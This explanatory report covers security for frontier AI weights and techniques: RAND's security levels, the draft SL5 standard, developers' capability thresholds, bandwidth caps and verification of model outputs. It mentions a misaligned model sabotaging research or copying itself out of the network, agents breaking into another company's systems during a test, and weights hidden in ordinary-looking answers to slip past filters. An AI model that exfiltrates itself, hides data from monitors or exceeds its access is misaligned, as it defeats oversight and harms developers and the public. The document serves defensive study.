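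RAND thinks its scores may be too low. Attackers probably have methods that the experts do not know about, and many of the national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. But RAND also discarded opinions that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not use a method it had already used. This tends to raise scores, because public cases can show that an attack is possible but almost never that it is impossible. The hidden attacks seem to be the larger source of error, though it is hard to be sure.

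### From benchmark to standard

RAND advises security teams to treat its benchmarks as information to adapt to their own systems, not as rules. It describes them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

RAND used fixed levels even though general frameworks have moved away from them in recent years. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations of every kind, is one that now asks each organisation to set its own requirements. This makes the guidance easier to fit to a particular business, but two organisations can follow it and still have very different ideas of what is secure. RAND considers this reasonable when an organisation mainly risks its own money, but it is a problem when the public would also suffer from a breach. Frameworks for a narrow type of system, such as RAND's examples of standards for industrial control systems and cryptographic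 devices, have often kept their levels because the systems have more in common.

The argument for fixed levels fits frontier developers well because there are few of them, they protect similar files, and much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. But a fixed list can draw a company's attention away from its own weak points, as RAND admits.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators, has begun to turn the levels into something more like a standard. It published a first draft in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) keeps OC5 as the attacker to defeat and writes its requirements as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue behind FISMA and FedRAMP, partly because many organisations already use that catalogue. Besides model weights, the draft covers research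 secrets, the data that goes into models and the outputs that a rival could learn from. It aims to prevent tampering and outages as well as theft.

A standard in this form is easier to adopt and inspect, but a company can satisfy every item without showing that it could stop an OC5 attacker. The drafters acknowledge that they do not know whether private vetting of staff can be good enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state.

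### Techniques as well as weights

RAND's levels cover only model weights. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, extended the scheme to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve models. They kept the five classes of attacker and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which add protections beyond those for weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by written submission, and held follow-up interviews with eight. The participants judged whether each class of attacker could carry out each attack and how well defences would work. The researchers then compared these judgments to find security levels that were too weak or too strict. They list 44 attack vectors and count 38 as inherited from the earlier report. The six new ones mostly involve watching and listening,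 such as reading a screen over somebody's shoulder, drawing a researcher out in conversation, or learning from a former employee.

The results for techniques differ sharply from those for weights. In 2024, all five human intelligence methods scored 1 for both OC1 and OC2. In the newer work, participants rated exploiting human weaknesses as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Techniques, unlike weights, can leak in conversation. The transformer's attention mechanism, the basis of today's language models, is simple enough that an eavesdropper could have learned it from a phone call.

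The two kinds of theft also help different thieves. Anyone with enough chips to run stolen weights can use them immediately, but gets only that one model. A stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. The researchers give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this method before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have made every later model much more useful.

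Protecting weights alone therefore works best against thieves who could never train a frontier model themselves, such as criminal gangs, and worst against rich states with their own data centres, which are the main reason for having SL4 and SL5. At the rate of progress the researchers cite, techniques a year ahead of a rival's would need only about a third of the computing for the same result. A state that could not steal weights protected at SL5 might find it easier to recruit a few researchers and train its own model.

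An attacker that stole only the insights would still have to pay for the training, and its advantage may not last, since others often discover the same technique independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights if it thinks the weights are the likelier target. The higher insight levels also burden researchers more than the corresponding weight levels do, restricting their travel, remote work and conversations because insights can leak through them.

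Some experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding against emissions were worth the money, but most of those from intelligence thought these measures essential for defending against states. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether the intelligence specialists know of attacks they cannot describe or are used to working where cost matters less.

### Attackers with AI

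RAND's 2024 scores describe what attackers could do at the time. RAND marked seven methods as likely to change very rapidly, including password guessing, social engineering (tricking people into helping) and all the AI-specific attacks. It did not mark the discovery of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker), which scored 1 for OC1, 2 for OC2 and 4 for OC3.

AI has since become very good at finding zero-days. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which found and exploited them in every major operating system and web browser without human direction, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* from the Washington think tank CSIS. On 1 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, which had no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies'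 *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

It is less clear how much of this has reached weaker attackers. The best controlled evidence comes from *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for the institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants, novices and technically trained people below expert level, attempted three complete attacks, half of them with AI help. Most differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants.

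That suggests OC1 and OC2 had gained little from AI by the start of 2026. But the trial used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are now well behind the best models. Half of the AI group also had requests refused, and an attacker running an open or stolen model could remove those refusals.

Evidence from real attacks is newer. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, as attackers combine automated hacking tools with cheap open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It added that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker nothing new. So far AI seems to have made ordinary attacks faster and cheaper, and the abilities shown in the laboratory have not spread widely. That could change quickly as cheaper models catch up.

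The definitions of the classes can still apply despite all this, because they compare an operation with the work of a certain number of people. A lone amateur whose AI agents do the work of ten professionals for several months is running an OC3 operation, whatever they spent. But the number of people in each class changes. SL3 would still mean protection against OC3, but a regulator could no longer assume that OC3 meant a few dozen well-known gangs. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 work, expects in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI will particularly strengthen attackers with fewer resources.

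A single scale also fits amateurs with AI tools badly. AI can find software flaws and write convincing emails, but it cannot give a teenager legal cover, a wiretap on a telephone exchange or a spy who passes a job interview. The same attacker might be OC4 in software and OC2 in everything else. RAND knowingly combined several dimensions into one, which was reasonable for human organisations because money usually buys all of them together. A regulator using the scheme now would do better to rescore the software methods separately. If amateurs' chance of finding a usable zero-day had passed 20 per cent, RAND's rule would move defences against zero-days from SL2 down to SL1.

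Defenders have the same tools, however. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, has said that AI helps companies find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Frontier developers are unusually well placed to do this because they can use their best models on their own code before anyone else has them.

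Those same models may also become attackers. A model that works as an engineer inside a developer's network has an insider's access, which places it in OC3, but its hacking skills may be well above that class. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, recommends treating such models as a new type of insider threat. The task force accepts this in its draft standard, because a misaligned model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the network. For now, the standard relies on the overlap between defences against states and defences against models, and leaves measures aimed specifically at AI models to later versions.

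## Which models must meet which level

RAND left companies and governments to decide which models need which security level. Frontier developers base this decision on capability thresholds. Each company lists abilities it considers dangerous, tests its models for them, and promises stricter safeguards, including tighter security for the weights, once a model reaches a threshold.

### The rules at three companies

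Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to RAND's scale, adopting RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of measures. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each "critical capability level", the point at which a model without safeguards could add to the risk of severe harm. The lowest recommendation is Security Level 2+, for models that give people with modest resources serious help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and for models that greatly assist cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. Google DeepMind created this level by adding defences against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers to RAND's SL2, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI progress, and SL4 for one that can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at about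 the same cost.

Google DeepMind stops at level 2+ for weapons because it thinks the people such a model would help most probably couldn't steal it. This reasoning holds only if the thief is also the user. A state agency or large gang could steal the weights and then publish or sell them, and Google DeepMind itself warns that a leak could be highly damaging. For cyberattacks, it says states might want the model, but argues that defenders can use AI too, so the benefit of stricter security would not justify slowing research.

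OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard. For a Critical model, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate controls. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was revising the framework, but it rated its November models on the same scale, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

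Anthropic calls its tiers AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is 3.4, in effect since July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The table below uses version 2.2 because Anthropic first put its ASL-3 security into effect under it. Version 2.2 applied from May 2025 until a complete rewrite in February 2026. Its ASL-3 security standard covered criminals and corporate spies but not states that specifically targeted Anthropic.

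| Company | Ability that triggers the standard | Security standard | Attackers included | Attackers left out | Place on RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Helping people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction, or automating entry-level AI research | ASL-3 | Criminal groups, company spies, most insiders, untargeted state hacking | States targeting the company, sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state | Between SL2 and SL3 |
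| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes | ASL-4 | Not defined | Not defined | None |
| OpenAI | High in any of the three areas | High controls | Not defined | Not defined | None |
| OpenAI | Critical in any of the three areas | Halt until OpenAI specifies controls | Not defined | Not defined | None |
| Google DeepMind | Severe misuse through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Level 2+ | Insiders, well-funded non-state groups | States | Between SL2 and SL3 |
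| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster AI progress | SL3 | Crime syndicates, insiders | States | SL3 |
| Google DeepMind | Full automation of AI research teams | SL4 | Most standard state operations | Top-priority state operations | SL4 |

None of these thresholds calls for SL5. Companies can also set very different requirements for the same ability. A model that can break into well-defended systems unaided is at OpenAI's top tier, where development should stop until the company has specified new controls. Google DeepMind has only one cyber threshold, so it would require Level 2+ for the same model.

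Google DeepMind's levels are also recommendations for the whole industry. The company reserves the right to decide that weaker security is adequate, for instance if it matches what other companies apply to models of similar ability. It says the whole field must adopt SL4. This is partly reasonable, because guarding one model closely does little good if a thief can get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for all.

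### Scoring the companies' promises

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored risk governance and another scored everything else, giving each criterion between 0 and 100 per cent. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment.

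Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and Google DeepMind with 20. The median was 18. A company that matched the best existing answer on every criterion would have scored 54, so much of what the researchers wanted already existed somewhere in the industry.

The most important criterion for graded protection is how secure the weights must be once a model reaches a given ability, which the researchers call a containment threshold. Most companies scored below 50 per cent on this criterion. OpenAI had the lowest score, 10 per cent, because it did not state how much security would be sufficient. Google DeepMind scored 75 per cent because it cited RAND's levels and explained its choices. Citing RAND also made it one of only two companies to score above zero for measurable thresholds.

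The researchers scored security measures separately, and the companies ranked differently. Amazon scored highest, at 74, for nearly three pages of detail that named particular encryption standards. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 40. Meta scored 75 for its containment thresholds but 10 for its measures. It described how secure the weights should be but said hardly anything about how it would secure them. OpenAI, by contrast, describes its High controls in fair detail but gives no target for an outsider to check them against.

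The researchers scored only the published frameworks, so a company with good security but a vague document does badly. They checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, so a threshold set far too high could still score well. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that got the best mark for qualitative containment thresholds, 90 per cent. The finding on vagueness still seems sound, because anyone can check whether OpenAI's framework specifies the attackers it is meant to stop.

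### Changing the rules

A threshold is less useful if the company can move it when a model gets close. Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That day, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under ASL-3, as it reported in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

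In its change log, Anthropic (2026) described this as a minor revision. On RAND's scale it is a fairly large one, because SL3 requires a developer to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates. The new wording still covers crime syndicates but no longer covers the insiders who would be hardest to stop. Anthropic may have learned, while building the controls, that it could not honestly promise to stop a skilled employee with legitimate access. It announced the change openly. But it lowered the requirement just before having to meet it, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have met the old one.

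xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went further, according to the SaferAI researchers. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework appeared in August without them. xAI also replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give outsiders access to some material.

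Other changes have made the requirements stricter. Google DeepMind (2025) first attached security levels to its thresholds in February 2025. In April 2026 it raised the standard for misuse to Level 2+, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. It also added a lower set of thresholds that prompt an earlier review but have no fixed security level.

Anthropic's rewrite in February 2026 is harder to classify. It removed the company's promise to pause on its own if safeguards fell behind, though the SaferAI researchers remarked that Anthropic had at least explained the change. In April, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause. It has also changed its thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research since the rewrite. Some of these revisions are ordinary corrections to rules that nobody had tried before, and a company that never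 revised such rules would probably be paying less attention. But the people who decide whether a revision is a correction would also have to follow the old version if it stayed in force.

### One developer under four rules

Suppose a developer's best model can help a novice make a known biological weapon. The developer keeps the finished weights in a storage system. It is training a more capable successor on a large cluster of machines, and its staff talk to each other on an ordinary chat system. The four ways of assigning levels give these results:

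| System | Harm (MLPS) | Highest impact (FIPS 199) | Attacker (RAND) | Capability threshold (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight store | Level 4 | High | SL4 | Level 2+ |
| Training cluster | Level 4, or Level 2 if graded narrowly | High | SL4 | None until the successor reaches a threshold |
| Staff chat | Level 2 | Moderate | None | None |

Under the Chinese rules, a leak from the weight store would harm national security, which makes the store Level 4 if the harm is serious and Level 5 if it is especially serious. An outage would hurt only the company, but the store takes the higher of the two grades. The cluster contains the successor's unfinished weights, which by late in training would be at least as dangerous as the finished model, so it should also be Level 4. A developer that wanted a lower grade could describe the cluster as an internal research machine whose failure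 harms nobody else, and grade it Level 2. A leak from the chat system would mainly harm the company and its staff, and that kind of harm is graded no higher than Level 2 in the matrix.

Under FIPS 199, the store and the cluster both rate High for confidentiality, provided the developer counts harm to outsiders, as NIST's later guidance advises. The cluster also rates High for integrity, because someone who tampered with training could plant hidden behaviour in the new model. The chat rates Moderate, because leaked messages would cause serious but not catastrophic harm.

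RAND's method requires the developer to decide which attacker to stop. If the developer expects an ordinary operation by a foreign intelligence service, every system that holds weights, including the cluster, needs SL4. The chat holds no weights, so it gets no level. Its contents might still be valuable to a rival, and the levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed for research secrets would cover them.

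Google DeepMind's thresholds put the store at Level 2+, its lowest result in the table. The levels on these scales do not correspond exactly, but RAND's and Google DeepMind's are close enough to compare, and the gap reflects a real disagreement. The developer in the example chose SL4 because it expected a state to attack. Google DeepMind starts with the people a weapons model would help most, and judges that they are unlikely to be skilled at stealing weights.

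The cluster holds the more capable of the two models, but the threshold rule gives the cluster no level until somebody has tested that model and found that it has reached a threshold. The other three rules apply from the start, because they depend on what the cluster is for and who might attack it.

The chat system also puts the weights at risk, although it looks harmless under all four rules. Engineers paste passwords into chat, and an intruder who can read their messages can write a very convincing request for access. RAND's experts thought that even amateurs could steal credentials. A developer could protect the chat system at the same level as the weights, but it would be cheaper to make sure that no password or approval sent by chat is enough to reach the weights.

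The required level also depends on what the model can do, and a change in ability can move the schemes in different directions. If the model were useless for weapons but had greatly accelerated the developer's research, Google DeepMind's level for the store would rise from Level 2+ to SL3. The Chinese grade might fall, because the owner would find it hard to identify the harm to public order or national security. Faster research is dangerous mostly because of what it leads to, and a matrix based on the immediate consequences of a leak gives little importance to those later effects.

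### Developers that test their own models

In China, the owner of a system proposes its protection level, but the police can reject the proposal from Level 2 upward. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, sets the threshold for its own models, designs and runs the test, and interprets the result.

The best-documented case is OpenAI's Astra. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it was adding stronger protection and encryption for the weights and pausing work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that eleven days later a significant number of research jobs were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI rated the model Critical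 on 1 September and released it two days later.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. While taking that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that experts then set the model to work on a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke into both. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the framework's April 2025 revision, said the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded extremely high, but Astra reached it less than 17 months after the revision.

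This is fairly good evidence that a company will act on its own threshold even when doing so disrupts its work. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident in which its agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. But the weights of a model that might have been Critical already existed on 7 August, when OpenAI was still strengthening the protection around them. OpenAI had promised in its framework to halt development until Critical controls were specified. It stopped the work that fell short of its new controls and let the rest continue. Whether that kept the promise depends on when the controls counted as specified, which OpenAI also decided. It never said publicly which attackers the new controls were meant to stop.

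Other developers could easily end up in the same position, because they test at intervals and a thief could steal the weights at any time. Google DeepMind runs its full assessment before a model's first release and lighter checks on versions that have finished a round of later training. It sets alert thresholds below the real ones to give some warning. Anthropic's first policy included a similar margin, but the company admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish it. Other tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to do its best, such as asking it to reason step by step. Anthropic had also finished one round of tests three days late, and responded by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six.

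Testing has not become easier since. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate entry-level AI research, but said that ruling out this ability required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The thresholds for automated research also take a long time to meet. Google DeepMind's applies once a model *has been used* to accelerate progress substantially, and one of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months. Under either definition, a model would have been in daily use on many machines for a long time before its weights qualified for the stricter level.

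A developer can avoid this by acting on what it expects. Anthropic began building its ASL-3 protections while its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them. In November 2026 it announced, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research because of what it expected from future models, not anything it had observed in current ones. A forecast is even more subjective than a test, but it errs in the safer direction if the company is willing to make an unwelcome forecast.

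The alternative is to delay the model. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Pausing a release does little to prevent theft, because the weights are already on the company's machines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also put off training the next model by at least six weeks. That delay gives engineers time to improve security before there are new weights to steal. Six weeks is enough to tighten access rules or move research jobs to isolated machines, but far too short to reach SL5, which RAND thought might take five years.

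## What each level requires

China's MLPS and the American federal schemes mostly require ordinary good practice, such as strong logins, security logs and backups, with more required at each higher level. RAND's first two levels are similar. From SL3 upward, RAND's levels also require limits on what a developer's own staff can do with the weights, and SL5 would require chips with protections that current chips lack.

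### The Chinese baseline

MLPS takes its controls from a national standard, *GB/T 22239-2019* (2019), which has a chapter for each of Levels 1 to 4 and omits the requirements for Level 5. Each chapter starts with general requirements for all systems at that level, then adds extensions for cloud computing, mobile devices, the internet of things and industrial control. A factory therefore has to meet both the general and the industrial requirements.

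The general requirements cover ten domains. *等保 2.0 时代正式开启，网络安全新规全解析* (2019), an explainer from the accounting firm EY, groups them into five technical and five management domains. The examples below come from the Level 3 clauses in Open Security Architecture's *GB/T 22239-2019 Multi-Level Protection Scheme 2.0 (Level 3)*.

| Domain | Type | What the Level 3 clauses cover |
|---|---|---|
| Physical environment | Technical | Entry control, fire, power supply, electromagnetic protection |
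| Communication network | Technical | Network layout, protection of data in transit |
| Area boundary | Technical | Access control and intrusion prevention at the network's edge |
| Computing environment | Technical | Logins, access rights, encryption, backups, personal data |
| Management centre | Technical | Central control of security devices and logs |
| Management system | Management | Written policies and procedures |
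| Management organisation | Management | Security posts, approvals, internal checks |
| Personnel | Management | Hiring, departures, training, outside visitors |
| Construction | Management | Grading, design, purchasing, software development, testing |
| Operations | Management | Maintenance, vulnerabilities, configuration, incident response |

In *China*, an introduction to the standard, Fitzsimmons counts roughly 55 requirements at Level 1, 135 at Level 2 and 221 at Level 3, though the totals depend on how one counts sub-requirements. Level 3 tightens some Level 2 requirements. For example, a password is enough to log in at Level 2, but Level 3 requires a second proof of identity. Level 3 also adds new requirements, such as encrypting important data and running a central system that collects logs from every device and watches for attacks. In the audit, assessors scan a Level 2 system for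 known flaws, but at Level 3 they must carry out a penetration test, in which they try to break in.

Most of this would help protect model weights, but some of it would make them less secure. Level 3 requires enough network bandwidth for the busiest periods and a live copy of important data at another site. Both are sensible for a hospital, but for model weights the second copy brings the same risk as the backups in the American High baseline, and a fast connection would help a thief extract the files.

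### RAND's requirements from SL3 to SL5

At SL2, a developer keeps its weights on servers instead of laptops, encrypts them, gives staff hardware security keys and hires outsiders to test the system. RAND designed SL3 to defend against attackers who already have inside access, either as employees or as criminals using an employee's account, so many of the new measures limit what a legitimate login can do.

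An SL3 developer keeps the weights in a few central stores, on machines that are not used for less secure work. Even authorised researchers cannot read the files directly, and RAND suggests three ways for them to work with the weights. They can use functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as one that takes in text and returns text. They can run any code on a server that allows very little data to leave. Or they can work freely on an isolated computer in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

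Certification is difficult because a thief could steal all the weights by repeatedly calling a function that returns only one. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings fail all three tests because they need to read the complete weights.

RAND also limits how many people can have each kind of access. Up to 100 could run their own code on the output-limited server, 50 could use the isolated room and 20 could make copies. Copying the full weights to a new data centre also needs approval from several people, including an executive.

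At SL4, RAND assumes that attackers know of unreported flaws in almost any software, so it puts the most important protections in hardware. Simple chips that cannot run arbitrary code handle every connection to the machines holding the weights. Security logs travel one way to a separate network, where an intruder cannot edit them. Changes to code that touches the weights wait at least 24 hours so that several people can see them and object. The developer screens staff with direct access much as the US military screens people who handle nuclear weapons, and it vets its investors.

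SL5 adds armed guards, weekly inspections for drill holes and swapped cables, and personal protection for executives. Losing a key to the weights makes the data unrecoverable.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A few central stores on dedicated machines | Physically separate setups, with no phones or laptops nearby | An isolated network, or tamper-proof hardware |
| Data allowed out | Under 1% of the weights' size a year, for staff running their own code | About 5% a year over all connections, enforced in hardware | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |
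| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Security team | 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger | About 100 people | No new figure |
| Government standard to match | NIST SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 3 | FedRAMP High | Protection for top-secret compartmented information |

The standard at the bottom right covers intelligence that even people with a top-secret clearance need specific authorization to see.

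An independent layer is a defence that should hold even if every other one has failed. Suppose each layer has a 10 per cent chance of failing against a particular attack. The attacker would get through two layers 1 per cent of the time, four layers 0.01 per cent of the time, and eight layers once in 100 million attempts. These odds apply only if the layers are independent, but in practice they often share an administrator or a login system. RAND tells developers to test each layer separately and to treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system.

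### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues focused the first draft of their SL5 Standard on requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Their task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Their June 2026 update has 43 controls, the same number as the March draft.

The SL5 standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, which leaves blanks in many of its controls for each organisation to fill in. The standard quotes the controls word for word, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance. For example, NIST's control on leaks requires organisations to prevent them and test for them. The SL5 standard adds that hardware must limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

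A developer's SL5 network would have no connection to the internet. Systems with direct access to the weights could run only in weight enclaves inside that network. The enclaves would host training, fine-tuning, answering requests and research on the model's internals. Code must pass tests and receive a digital signature before it enters an enclave, and nobody may write and run code interactively there. Researchers and AI models can try out unreviewed code on confined machines elsewhere on the SL5 network.

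Each enclave has to fit within one facility, and no network may link two enclaves directly. Transfers too large for the bandwidth limit have to travel on encrypted disks. These rules would make it hard to train one model across several data centres, because the sites normally exchange large updates throughout training. The proposal suggests that some kinds of training could manage with one exchange a day by disk, but calls the idea speculative.

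All equipment on the SL5 network, including the researchers' terminals, sits in rooms built to the standard for American intelligence facilities. The rooms have soundproof walls, double-door entrances and shielding against radio signals, and normally no windows or wireless devices. The racks that process the most sensitive models need their own shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. The company's own security chief would approve the site.

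An isolated network cannot serve customers over the internet, so the standard covers only a developer's internal use of its models. The drafters mainly have in mind a company whose models do most of its AI research and that earns more from that research than from selling access. A developer that also sold access to the same model would need a second copy on connected machines, which a thief would target instead.

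### Vetting staff

Jobs fall into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances. The developer rescreens SenL-1 staff every 18 months and SenL-5 staff every 13. People at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. SenL-4 adds notice of travel and interviews with the employee and their referees, and SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after the person leaves.

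The lower tiers may matter less in practice than they appear to. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and every terminal on the SL5 network is in one of those rooms, so a SenL-4 researcher working there would need a SenL-5 escort all day. A developer with several hundred researchers would have to clear most of them to the top tier or employ many escorts. Clearing most of them would make the top tier far larger than the 50 people RAND would allow into its isolated room.

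It is also unclear how well a private company can vet its staff, since it can use only the sources the law opens to it. There is not yet an agreed way to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, or a settled view of how much monitoring privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow.

The drafters require encryption devices from two different suppliers on every link between sites, but still have doubts about long-distance links. They want developers to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for material planted to corrupt a model, but admit that nobody can reliably detect such material. They also have not decided how to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression systems that separate secure rooms share, or how low to set the bandwidth limit.

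### How slow the connection must be

A bandwidth cap works because weights are much larger than the text a model writes. The time needed to steal them is the file size divided by the connection speed. A 2-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits, so copying it out takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second and about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

A thief may not need the entire file. Developers often store each weight with 16 bits of precision, and models still work fairly well with 4. In some designs, different parts of the network handle different inputs, and RAND adds that a quarter of the weights in such a model might be dangerous on their own. It advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size.

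| Limit | All 2 terabytes | A useful tenth (200 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 19 days |
| 5% of the weights' size a year (RAND's SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |

A cap of 1 megabit gives the security team less than three weeks to notice the theft, as the right-hand column shows, although the cap looks safe in the middle column because a rival would get a six-month-old model.

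RAND's SL3 example has a similar weakness. RAND suggests limiting a server that runs researchers' code to 400 kilobytes an hour. (It describes this as about 100 bits a second, but the correct figure is nearly 900.) Alternatively, it suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take a 1-terabyte model, but an intruder controlling all 50 accounts would need only 20 months, or five months for a copy at 4 bits per weight. The 50 quotas also add up to 60 per cent of the model a year, far more than the 1 per cent RAND recommends in the same passage.

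The SL5 cap of 50 gigabytes a month would allow 30 per cent of a 2-terabyte model to leave each year. That looks looser than the SL4 cap, which applies to live connections, but at SL5 several people have to approve every transfer and each disk can hold no more than a hundredth of the weights.

A bandwidth cap of one megabit a second allows nearly 30,000 tokens of text a second. That would support several hundred AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each, which might be enough for a small research operation. The SL4 limit for a 2-terabyte model is about 25 kilobits a second, or some 700 tokens, so a busy developer would have to spread the work over many separate copies of the model.

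Each extra copy of the weights weakens the protection, because the output limits add up. If a developer ran 20 enclaves that each let out 5 per cent of the weights a year, a thief who controlled all of them could collect the whole model in a year. The problem is much larger for a big public service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one that sends out a terabyte of text a day, or about 93 megabits a second. At that volume, any cap on total output low enough to stop a thief would also cut off customers.

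### Checking answers for hidden weights

The alternative is to check the data leaving the servers. A thief who controlled the servers could disguise the weights as ordinary model answers and collect them by posing as a customer. Filters can catch answers full of random numbers or strange phrasing, but a careful thief can hide information in the word choices of normal-looking text.

Rinberg and colleagues' scheme relies on a model's choices being almost repeatable. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software randomly draws the next one using a starting number called a seed. Anyone who knows the seed can repeat the draw and should get the same token. A separate verification server reruns a random sample of past answers with their recorded seeds. If the thief has changed tokens to carry a message, the rerun will not match.

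The match is never perfect, even without interference, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and that order varies with how busy the server is. In the experiments, rounding could change the choice at about 2 per cent of tokens, and a thief has to hide the message there to avoid detection. If there are two plausible tokens at each of these points, the thief can send one bit per point, or 0.02 bits per token on average. Without checks, a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens lets the thief send 17 bits per token. By this rough calculation, checking reduces the thief's capacity to about 0.1 per cent of the original.

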